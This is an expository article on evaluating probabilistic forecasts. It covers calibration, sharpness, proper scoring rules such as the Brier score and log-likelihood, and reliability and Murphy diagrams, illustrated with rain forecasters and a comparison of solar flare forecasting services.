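# Evaluating predictive uncertainty: calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules for classifiers and regression models

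## Predicted probabilities, calibration, sharpness and proper scores

Predictive uncertainty is the part of a model's output that indicates how far the prediction may be off. An image classifier may give a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat, and a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature may include a margin of error. Evaluating this uncertainty means comparing many predictions with what actually happens. Many of the methods come from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Statisticians and economists later built a general theory around it, and machine learning researchers apply the same measures to neural networks.

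### What a prediction claims

For each input, a classifier gives every possible class a probability. These probabilities form the predictive distribution, and the probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. A network that gives 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to fox predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7.

A regression network predicts a continuous quantity. In a common design, it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. A mean of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 puts about 95% of the probability between 16 and 24 degrees. The variance has to cover both the noise in the outcome and the error from estimating the model's parameters on limited data. Lindgren (2026) adds the two together in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*.

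The predicted distribution should match the distribution of the outcome given the information available for the prediction, as Ziegel puts it in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*. Two forecasters can therefore give different probabilities of rain for the same day and both be right, if one of them has seen satellite images that the other hasn't. It also follows that nobody can look up the correct probability. As Ferrer and Ramos (2024) stress in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, a test set has a true label for every photograph but, except in simulations, no true probability to compare with the classifier's.

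A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast was correct. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, the day should still be dry one time in five. One day can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Similarly, 25 degrees is two and a half standard deviations above the regression network's mean, but a correct forecast of this kind should miss by at least that much, in either direction, about once in eighty cases. Evaluating forecasts therefore requires many predictions, and even then the evidence is statistical. Over 50 independent days that each have an 80% chance of rain, the number of rainy days averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 36 or 44 would be unremarkable, while 25 would be very hard to explain. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) notes that even a truthful forecaster can fail a formal test if the permitted error is small enough.

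### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose that it rains on 50 of 100 days, and that three forecasters each give a probability of rain every morning. A always says 0.5. B says 0.8 on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. B says 0.2 on the other 50, and it rains on 10 of them. C sorts the days as B does but says 1 where B says 0.8, and 0 where B says 0.2. We treat these frequencies as long-run frequencies to exclude chance variation.

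Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster is calibrated, 80% of the events it gives a probability of 80% happen, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. A is calibrated, since it rains on half of the days given 0.5. B is also calibrated. C is not, because rain falls on only 80% of the days when C calls it certain and on 20% of the days when C rules it out.

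Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. It can be measured by the variance each forecast implies, which is q(1 − q) for a stated probability q. This variance is 0.25 for A, 0.16 for B and zero for C, so C is the sharpest. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be this sharp by always stating 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore aim to make the distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. B is the best of the three by that standard, because only A and B are calibrated and B is sharper than A.

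A forecasts the overall frequency of the event every day, which meteorologists call climatology and others call the base rate. This forecast is calibrated by construction but useless for telling one day from another. The same is true of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies, which Ferrer and Ramos use to argue that calibration is weak evidence of a system's quality.

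Calibration can even favour the less useful forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a separate question about each: will he become pope? Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, with one success in a hundred. Someone else gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual pope, and 0.5% to the other 95. That forecast is much more informative and worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% ones do. (A single conclave is a tiny sample, so the example shows a weakness of the measurement as much as of the concept.)

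Calibration is still useful. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) calls it a natural minimal requirement that a decision-maker can use without knowing what information the forecaster had. Someone who receives only the number 0.8 can act on it safely if the forecaster is calibrated. But neither calibration nor sharpness is a sufficient test by itself. One way to account for both is to score every forecast against its outcome and average the scores.

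### Two scores for the same hundred days

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. On a day when B gives rain a probability of 0.8, B's Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. It rains on four in five of these days, so the average is 0.16. The average is also 0.16 on the days when B says 0.2, because it rains on one in five of them.

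| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Share of those days with rain | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| C | 1 or 0 | 80% or 20% | 0.20 | infinite |

B ranks first on both scores. C beats A on the Brier score but comes last on NLL, because C gave probability zero to something that happened and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The reversal would remain if C had predicted 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Its Brier score would be 0.196 and its NLL 0.929, which is still worse than A's NLL. C would match A on NLL if its probabilities were about 0.96 and 0.04.

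Both scores rank the conclave forecasters sensibly. The forecaster who names front-runners gets a Brier score of 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the one who gives every candidate 1%, and an NLL of 0.032, against 0.056.

With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all classes, while NLL uses only the probability of the class that occurred. If a classifier gives the true class 0.5, its NLL is 0.693 however it divides the rest, but its Brier score is 0.5 if one wrong class gets the whole remainder and 0.375 if two wrong classes share it equally. Brier's own formula summed over classes even for rain and no rain, so his scores range from 0 to 2, twice the values used here, but give the same rankings.

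### Why these scores reward an honest report

Under many of the verification schemes of Brier's day, a forecaster could improve his score by announcing something other than what he believed. Brier wanted a scheme that gave no such incentive, a property now called propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution he believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

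For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let the event have probability p and let the forecaster report q. With probability p the loss is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not involve q, so the forecaster controls only the first, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The two terms account for the table's figures. On the days when rain has a true frequency of 0.8, the second term is 0.16 for all three forecasters. The first term is 0.3² = 0.09 for A, 0 for B and 0.2² = 0.04 for C.

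The expected NLL also splits into a penalty for misreporting and a remainder that no report can remove:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The first bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The second is the Shannon entropy of the event, the uncertainty that remains when the probability is exactly right. At p = 0.8 the entropy is 0.500. A's report of 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.193, and C's report of 1 adds an infinite divergence.

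Absolute error looks just as reasonable as squared error and fails the test. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p),

a straight line in q. If p is above one half the line slopes downward, and the forecaster does best by reporting 1. If p is below one half, the best report is 0. Someone who believes in an 80% chance of rain expects to lose 0.32 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty, and on the hundred days absolute error duly ranks C first, ahead of B. The reason is that absolute error draws out the median, as Lindgren shows for continuous outcomes, and the median of a quantity that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise is simply 1. Regression has a trap of the same kind. Adding the predicted variance to the squared error seems to penalise vague forecasts fairly, but the forecaster then does best by reporting a variance of zero.

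Measured calibration error has a related defect. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster states each probability only once, so the observed frequency at that value is either 0 or 1, and the average gap between forecast and frequency is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. Selecting models on calibration error alone therefore rewards moving towards A. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration error should be used during development to detect when a model's outputs need adjusting, and that proper scores should decide which model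 is better. Their conclusion seems right for choosing between models.

### The general form

The Brier score and NLL have the same structure. In both, the honest forecaster's expected loss is a function of p that rises from zero at p = 0 to a peak at one half and falls back to zero at p = 1. It is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and the Shannon entropy for NLL. Both functions are concave, meaning that the curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Write H for such a function and H′ for its slope. Then

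S(q, y) = H(q) + (y − q)H′(q)

is a proper score for a report q and an outcome y of 0 or 1. Putting in H(q) = q(1 − q) gives back (1 − q)² for rain and q² for a dry day.

If the event has probability p, the expected loss from reporting q is H(q) + (p − q)H′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve H at q. A tangent to a concave curve never runs below the curve, so the expected loss is at least H(p), and reporting q = p attains this minimum. Conversely, every proper score has a concave H. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in p. Under a proper score, the honest report gives the lowest expected loss at each p, so H is the minimum of a family of straight lines and is therefore concave. Absolute error shows that a concave H is not enough by itself to make a score proper. Its expected loss under honest reporting is 2p(1 − p), which is concave, but the lines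 for the different reports cross that curve instead of being tangent to it.

For any finite number of classes the formula becomes

S(q, i) = H(q) + hᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼhⱼ,

where q is now the list of stated probabilities, i the class that occurred, and h the slope of H at q in each direction. Leaving aside technical conditions about infinite values, every proper score has this form, and a strictly concave H gives a strictly proper one. McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the result in 1956 and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it to general outcomes, including continuous ones.

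For classification accuracy, H is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so its graph is made of two straight lines. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects the same accuracy after reporting 0.8, 0.51 or 1. This is why B and C have the same accuracy, with both right on 80% of days.

### Which score is right about C

Under a proper score, no forecaster can do better on average than one who reports the true distribution, but propriety doesn't determine how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that no choice of score avoids this. The order depends on what people use the forecasts for.

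A market trader can rent a cover for the stall each day, and loses 100 euros if rain catches the stall uncovered. The trader rents whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds the rent divided by the loss. If the rent is 10 euros, a trader who follows A rents every day and pays 1,000 euros over the hundred days. A trader who follows C pays 500 euros to rent on 50 days and loses another 1,000 on the ten days when C wrongly ruled out rain. If the rent is 40 euros, following A still means renting every day, which costs 4,000 euros, while following C costs 2,000 in rent and 1,000 in damage. Following C costs less than following A when the ratio of rent to loss is between 0.2 and 0.8, and more outside that range. At every ratio, following B costs the same as following the better of the two.

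Schervish showed in 1989, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that proper scores for yes-or-no events are weighted averages over such decisions. The Brier score weights all ratios between 0 and 1 equally, so C's advantage in the middle outweighs its losses at the ends. NLL weights a ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1, where C does badly. Someone who must guard against rare disasters with cheap precautions therefore has reason to prefer NLL.

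Miscalibration does not always do this much harm. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares A with a forecaster who is certain and correct on 99% of days. On the remaining 1%, this forecaster says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but at least as useful as A in every decision problem.

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.0475 when b is 5%. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. A forecaster who perfectly predicts the outcomes of the 5% questions but answers 50% on all the others averages 0.125. Another who always answers 5% on the 5% questions but scores 0.15 on the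 others averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

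## Solar flare forecasts: the reliability diagram and the parts of a score

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. Strong flares disrupt radar and radio on the daylit side of the Earth, so several weather services and research institutes publish a daily probability that one will occur. In 2017 the teams behind these forecasts met in Nagoya, Japan, to compare their performance directly for the first time. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* (Leka, Park et al., 2019) reports the results for 2016 and 2017. Most forecasts come out around midnight and cover the next 24 hours. One of the forecast events is a flare of class C1.0 or above, meaning that the X-ray flux measured by satellites reaches a millionth of a watt per square metre. Flares of this size occurred on 188 of the 731 days.

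The records have many gaps, so *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses only the 577 days for which nine of the forecasts were complete. A flare occurred on 30.3% of these days. The paper examines four forecasts closely: NOAA (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration), SIDC (Royal Observatory of Belgium), ASSA (Korean Space Weather Center) and MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin).

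### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram estimates the calibration curve, which is the actual frequency of the event as a function of the stated probability. The traditional method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and sorts the forecasts into them. Each bin becomes a point whose horizontal position is the average stated probability in the bin and whose height is the share of the days in that bin on which the event happened. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overprediction, because the event happened less often than forecast, and points above it indicate underprediction.

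Brier printed the numbers for such a diagram in 1950, as a table of 85 rain forecasts in five bins:

| Stated probability of rain | Share of cases with rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts carried information. But the forecaster was overconfident about rain, which fell in only half of the cases he gave 80% or more. Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. Brier also noted that the table needs the number of forecasts in each bin, since a forecaster who almost always says 30% is of little use even if his rare 90% forecasts are accurate. Reliability diagrams therefore usually include a histogram of the stated probabilities.

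Leka and colleagues add a horizontal line at the overall frequency of flares. A forecast with no discrimination has all its points near this line, because flares are equally common whatever probability it gives. A perfect forecast has points only in the bottom left and top right corners.

The weakness of the method is the choice of bins. Take six made-up days:

| Day | Stated probability of a flare | Flare (1) or none (0) |
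|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0 |

With two equal bins, the lower one has one flare in four days and the upper one has one in two, so the curve rises from 0.25 to 0.50. With three equal bins, the frequencies are 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so the curve falls. Six days are far too few for a real diagram, but the number of bins can also change the curve's shape in larger samples. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different shapes. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near a stated probability of 0.25, which the other methods do not support.

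### Pooling adjacent violators

Their remedy, which they call CORP, chooses the bins from the data. It assumes that the calibration curve never falls, meaning that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower event frequency. Under this assumption, any fall in the observed frequencies must be noise, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm removes it by averaging.

For the six days above, the algorithm takes the outcomes in order of stated probability (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and works from left to right.

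1. Day 2 is higher than day 1, so both values stand.
2. Day 3 is lower than day 2. The algorithm pools the two days and gives each the average, 1/2.
3. Day 4, with a value of 0, is lower than 1/2. It joins the pool, which now has one flare in three days and a value of 1/3. This is still above day 1, so there is nothing more to pool on the left.
4. Day 5 has a value of 1 and stands for the moment.
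5. Day 6 is lower than day 5, so these two days form a pool with a value of 1/2, which is above 1/3.

The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2. If a new pool had ended up below the one to its left, the two would have merged as well. Plotting these values against the stated probabilities gives the CORP reliability diagram. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the frequency of the event in that bin. No other non-decreasing sequence has a lower average Brier score on these six outcomes, or a lower average under any other proper score.

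One of the forecasts in the Niamey data is the share of 52 weather simulations that produce rain. The algorithm put shares from 9/52 to 20/52 into one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and shares from 21/52 to 42/52 into another, where it rained 48.1% of the time. Rain was therefore about as likely after a forecast of 40% as after a forecast of 80%.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated forecasts whose true calibration curve they knew. CORP had a smaller average squared error than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or bins holding equal numbers of forecasts, at every sample size they tried. With a fixed number of bins, the estimate also generally does not converge to the true curve as the sample grows, because each bin averages over a range of probabilities.

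The assumption of a rising curve is usually harmless, but it can hide information. Suppose forecaster B from the first section mixes up his two forecasts and says 0.2 when the chance of rain is 80% and 0.8 when it is 20%. The observed frequency of rain then falls as the forecast rises, so the algorithm pools all the days and draws a flat line at 0.5. B appears unable to tell wet days from dry ones, although his forecasts would separate them well if they were reversed. An ordinary diagram with two bins would reveal the mistake, so a binned diagram is worth checking too if there is reason to suspect that the order is wrong.

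A reliability diagram should also show how far chance alone could have moved the curve. To build a consistency band, we assume the stated probabilities are true, draw a random outcome for each day, refit the curve, and repeat this many times. The middle 90% of the fitted heights at each stated probability form a band around the diagonal. A curve that leaves this band is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band instead surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. We build it the same way, but draw the outcomes from the fitted probabilities.

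The curves for NOAA and ASSA stay mostly inside their consistency bands. The curves for SIDC and MCSTAT lie below the diagonal, so both overpredict flares. The bands assume that the days are independent or at least exchangeable, which is doubtful here. An active group of sunspots can face the Earth for many days and produce flares on several of them, so the 577 days probably provide less evidence than 577 independent days would, and the bands may be too narrow.

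### Splitting the Brier score

A forecast can score poorly because its probabilities are wrong or because it fails to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score splits exactly into three parts, which measure these two faults and the difficulty of the task.

Suppose that a forecaster uses K different probabilities. He states qₖ on nₖ of the N days, and the event happens on a fraction fₖ of those days. The first section showed that the expected Brier score of a report q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p) if the event has probability p. The same algebra holds for observed frequencies, so the average score on the days with forecast qₖ is (qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Over all days this gives

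Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ).

Now let f be the overall frequency of the event. It is the average of the fₖ, weighted by the number of days, so the average of fₖ² equals f² plus the variance of the fₖ. The second sum is therefore f(1 − f) minus that variance, and

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the points of the reliability diagram to the diagonal. Discrimination is their average squared distance from the horizontal line at f, and it is subtracted, so it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, so it depends only on the outcomes. Meteorologists call the first two terms reliability and resolution, which is confusing because a large "reliability" term means an unreliable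 forecast.

The three forecasters from the first section give a simple check. It rains on half of the days, so uncertainty is 0.25 for all three.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B (0.8 or 0.2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C (1 or 0) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

B and C sort the days in the same way and have the same discrimination. C's extra sharpness appears only as miscalibration.

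The formula also explains the line marked "no skill" in the diagrams of Leka and colleagues. A bin improves on the constant forecast if (qₖ − fₖ)² is smaller than (fₖ − f)², that is, if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line at f. The no-skill line runs halfway between the two.

In 1950, Brier worked out the score of the best constant forecast, which is the uncertainty term, and remarked that a better score requires both more extreme forecasts and a closer relation between forecast and observed frequencies. Allan Murphy derived the full decomposition in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended it in 1982 to every proper score for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). In the general version, the score's divergence replaces the squared distances,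 and its entropy replaces f(1 − f). For NLL, these are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter route. Calculate the average score three times: S for the original forecasts, S_C for the recalibrated ones, and S_R for the constant forecast f. Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R

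is true for any score whatever, because the extra terms cancel. The first bracket is miscalibration, since it is the improvement that recalibration brings. The second is discrimination, the advantage that the recalibrated forecast has over the constant one. For the Brier score, replacing each qₖ with fₖ gives back Murphy's terms.

If every day has a different stated probability, replacing each one with its own observed frequency would replace it with the outcome, so CORP uses the values from the pooling algorithm as the recalibrated forecasts. On the six made-up days, the Brier score is 0.296 for the original forecasts, 0.194 for the pooled values and 0.222 for the constant forecast of 1/3. Miscalibration is therefore 0.101 and discrimination 0.028. Neither can be negative, because the pooled values score at least as well on these data as the original forecasts or any constant forecast.

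Binning makes the split inexact here. With two bins on the same six days, Murphy's three terms add up to 0.222, but the true score is 0.296. Siegert explains that binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin. The terms are correct for those averaged forecasts, which are much better than the originals in this example.

The recalibrated values come from the same outcomes they are scored on, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets some measured miscalibration. In real samples of 100 days, B's frequencies would differ a little from 80% and 20%, and his miscalibration term would average 0.0032 instead of zero. A calibrated forecaster who used the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would average about 0.003 over 577 independent days, so a term of this size for the flare forecasts is little evidence of miscalibration.

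### Four forecasts under three scores

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the CORP split to the Brier score, NLL and the misclassification rate, which is the share of days on which a forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. The uncertainty component is the same for all four forecasts, at 0.211 for the Brier score, 0.614 for NLL and 0.303 for the misclassification rate.

| | NOAA | SIDC | ASSA | MCSTAT |
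|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| Brier: miscalibration | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Brier: discrimination | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| NLL | 0.449 | 0.515 | infinite | 0.587 |
| NLL: miscalibration | 0.027 | 0.036 | infinite | 0.101 |
| NLL: discrimination | 0.191 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
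| Misclassification: miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Misclassification: discrimination | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.036 | 0.071 |

NOAA is the best of the four on every score and has the highest discrimination. Its Brier score is 32% lower than that of a constant forecast of 30.3%, while MCSTAT's is only 9% lower.

ASSA and MCSTAT have similar Brier scores for different reasons. ASSA is about as well calibrated as NOAA but separates flare days from quiet days poorly. MCSTAT separates them about as well as SIDC but overpredicts. According to Zhu and Ebert's notes on forecast verification, statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution, so recalibration would help MCSTAT much more than ASSA. With its miscalibration removed, MCSTAT's Brier score would be 0.159, about the same as SIDC's 0.158 and well below ASSA's 0.176. These figures are optimistic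 because the correction uses the same 577 days, but the order would probably hold on new data.

Under the misclassification rate, SIDC's miscalibration of 0.038 means that recalibration would put about 22 more of the 577 days on the correct side of 50%. The constant forecast never predicts a flare, so its misclassification rate is the share of days with flares, 0.303.

ASSA's infinite NLL means that at least once it gave probability zero to what happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that NLL treats such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin" and takes small differences between small probabilities too seriously. The infinite value does hide how ASSA performed on other days, although its discrimination under NLL is finite and the lowest of the four, which agrees with the Brier score. However, a forecaster who states zero tells users that no precaution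 is worth taking, however little it costs, and a score that barely penalizes this would be wrong for some of them.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also measures discrimination. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flare day has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet day, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for both B and C, so C's miscalibration does not affect it. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the discrimination term because it is in the same units as the score, so a reader can compare it with the miscalibration term.

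Comparing miscalibration and discrimination is important when a forecast is good in one respect and bad in the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for the probability that US output will shrink. Over 61 quarters, the average of all the economists' next-quarter forecasts had a Brier score of 0.118, and one frequent participant had a worse score of 0.143. The average was less well calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.045 against 0.019, but its discrimination was better, at 0.104 against 0.053. Someone who selected forecasts on calibration alone would have chosen the individual economist. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, point out that averaging forecasts generally does not preserve calibration, even if each forecast is calibrated.

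The discrimination term does not measure how much discrimination was possible. Suppose that half of all cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half 10%, and that a forecaster always says 50%. His miscalibration is zero and his Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who knew which kind each case was could score 0.09 on average, so the other 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds. The three-part split cannot separate these two amounts, because it uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Separating them requires a good estimate of the true probability given all the available inputs.

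Nobody has such an estimate for solar flares. Leka and colleagues write that it is still unknown whether flares are inherently random or whether a better understanding would make them predictable. However, NOAA's discrimination is 0.038 higher than ASSA's, so ASSA's forecasts leave out at least roughly that much information that was available to forecasters at the time.

### Who uses the forecast

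ASSA has a better Brier score than MCSTAT but a worse NLL. Which is better depends on the user. In the cost-loss model, a user pays for protection when the probability of the event exceeds the ratio of cost to loss, as the market trader in the first section did. For example, a solar observatory can pay c for extra staff on a given day, and loses data worth L if a flare occurs without them, so its ratio is θ = c/L.

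Even with perfect foresight, the observatory would pay c on every flare day. Its avoidable losses are c when it hires staff for a quiet day and L − c when it misses a flare. Dividing by L gives θ for a false alarm and 1 − θ for a miss. The average of these scaled losses over all days is the elementary score at θ. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because the forecast affects it only by being above or below θ.

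Proper scores for yes-or-no events are weighted averages over such decisions (see the first section), and therefore of elementary scores. Schervish proved this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and a short calculation shows it for the two main scores, Brier and NLL. On a quiet day, a forecast of q causes a false alarm for every user whose θ is below q. If all values of θ have weight 2, the total loss is the integral of 2θ from 0 to q, which is q². On a flare day, the users with θ above q miss the flare, and the total loss is the integral of 2(1 − θ) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)², so this weighting gives the Brier score. With weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), the two integrals are −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, which gives NLL. The misclassification rate puts all the weight on users with θ = 1/2.

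One can plot the elementary score for every θ instead of choosing weights. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) named this plot the Murphy diagram and extended it from probabilities to forecasts of averages and quantiles. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary score, so that the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at θ = 1/2 is the misclassification rate.

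C leads to the same decisions at every θ. It causes a false alarm on 10% of all days and a miss on another 10%, so its curve is a flat line at 0.2θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2. A's curve rises in a straight line from 0 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 0.5, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at θ = 1. B's curve matches C's between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 and A's elsewhere. The areas under the curves are the Brier scores, which are 0.25 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.20 for C.

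If one curve is never above another, the first forecast is at least as good for every user of this kind and under every proper score. NOAA's curve is never above ASSA's, and it is below SIDC's at almost every θ. The curves of ASSA and MCSTAT cross, with MCSTAT better for θ up to about 0.30 and ASSA better above 0.50. An observatory that can hire staff for a fifth of the value of the data would therefore do better with MCSTAT than with ASSA, but not if it must pay 60% of the value. MCSTAT's overprediction does little harm to users who would take precautions at low probabilities anyway.

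The results are more extreme for stronger flares. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared 17 forecasts over 431 days for class M1.0, which is ten times the C1.0 threshold. The Japanese service NICT, which issues only probabilities of 0 or 1 for these flares, had by far the best Brier score and the lowest curve at most values of θ, but its NLL was infinite. Most of the forecasts had a worse NLL than a constant forecast of the overall frequency. However, these flares occurred on only about 15 of the days (3.5%), so a few lucky or unlucky forecasts could change the ranking. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between two curves with a confidence band, which seems essential with so few events.

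### Choosing the weights on purpose

Researchers who compare machine learning models often don't know who will use them. They report NLL, the Brier score and binned ECE, which averages the gaps between the points of a binned reliability diagram and the diagonal. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) examine which decisions these measures represent. They call a measure decision-aligned with a family of decisions if those decisions can be weighted so that they always rank the models in the same order as the measure does.

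For yes-or-no decisions, NLL, the Brier score and accuracy are aligned, with the weights given above. Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. NLL puts unlimited weight on users who hardly need a forecast because one type of error does them almost no harm. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, although in medicine, for example, missing a disease is often much worse than treating a healthy patient. If it is nine times worse, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%, but half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 50%. This criticism of the Brier score is fair when something is known about the users, but it seems too harsh in general, because equal weights are reasonable when nothing is known.

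Binned ECE is not aligned under any weighting, because changing one forecast can improve or worsen it depending on which other forecasts are in the bin. The same change affects a user's total loss by the same amount whatever the other forecasts are, since the loss on one day does not depend on the forecasts for other days.

Some decisions do not fit the cost-loss model. When a recommender system shows a user the ten most promising items, all that matters is which items are in the top ten. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven classification measures they study is aligned with this task, because all of them are also affected by changes among items that the system would never show. For regression, they consider a user who accepts a prediction if its stated variance is small enough and otherwise pays a fixed fee to consult an expert. NLL is aligned with this decision only if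 the variances and fees stay above some minimum, and then it gives the most weight to the smallest fees.

They propose choosing a plausible weighting and averaging the users' losses accordingly. Suppose the users of the rain forecasts have ratios spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. Over that range, the average height of the Murphy curves is 0.15 for A, 0.133 for B and 0.20 for C. Under this weighting C is worse than A, although C has the better Brier score.

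In their main experiments, Schneider and colleagues ranked ten classifiers and ten regression models, each on five datasets, first by the measures and then by the results of the decisions. They repeated this on 100 resampled test sets. The new measures agreed best with the results of the decisions they were designed for. This was almost guaranteed, because the measures are averages over those same decisions.

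The case studies are a stronger test because their payoffs come from other sources. In one, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead, bids only when its forecast is certain enough, and can face a penalty for delivering too much or too little. Schneider and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The median was −0.16 for NLL, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for both of the new measures. The new measures therefore did better than the usual ones, but still not well, since a τ of 0.16 means that only about 58% of the pairs of models are in the right order. The 5th-to-95th percentile range includes zero for all the measures. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two studies of lending, even though some of the actual costs differed strongly from the weights they had assumed.

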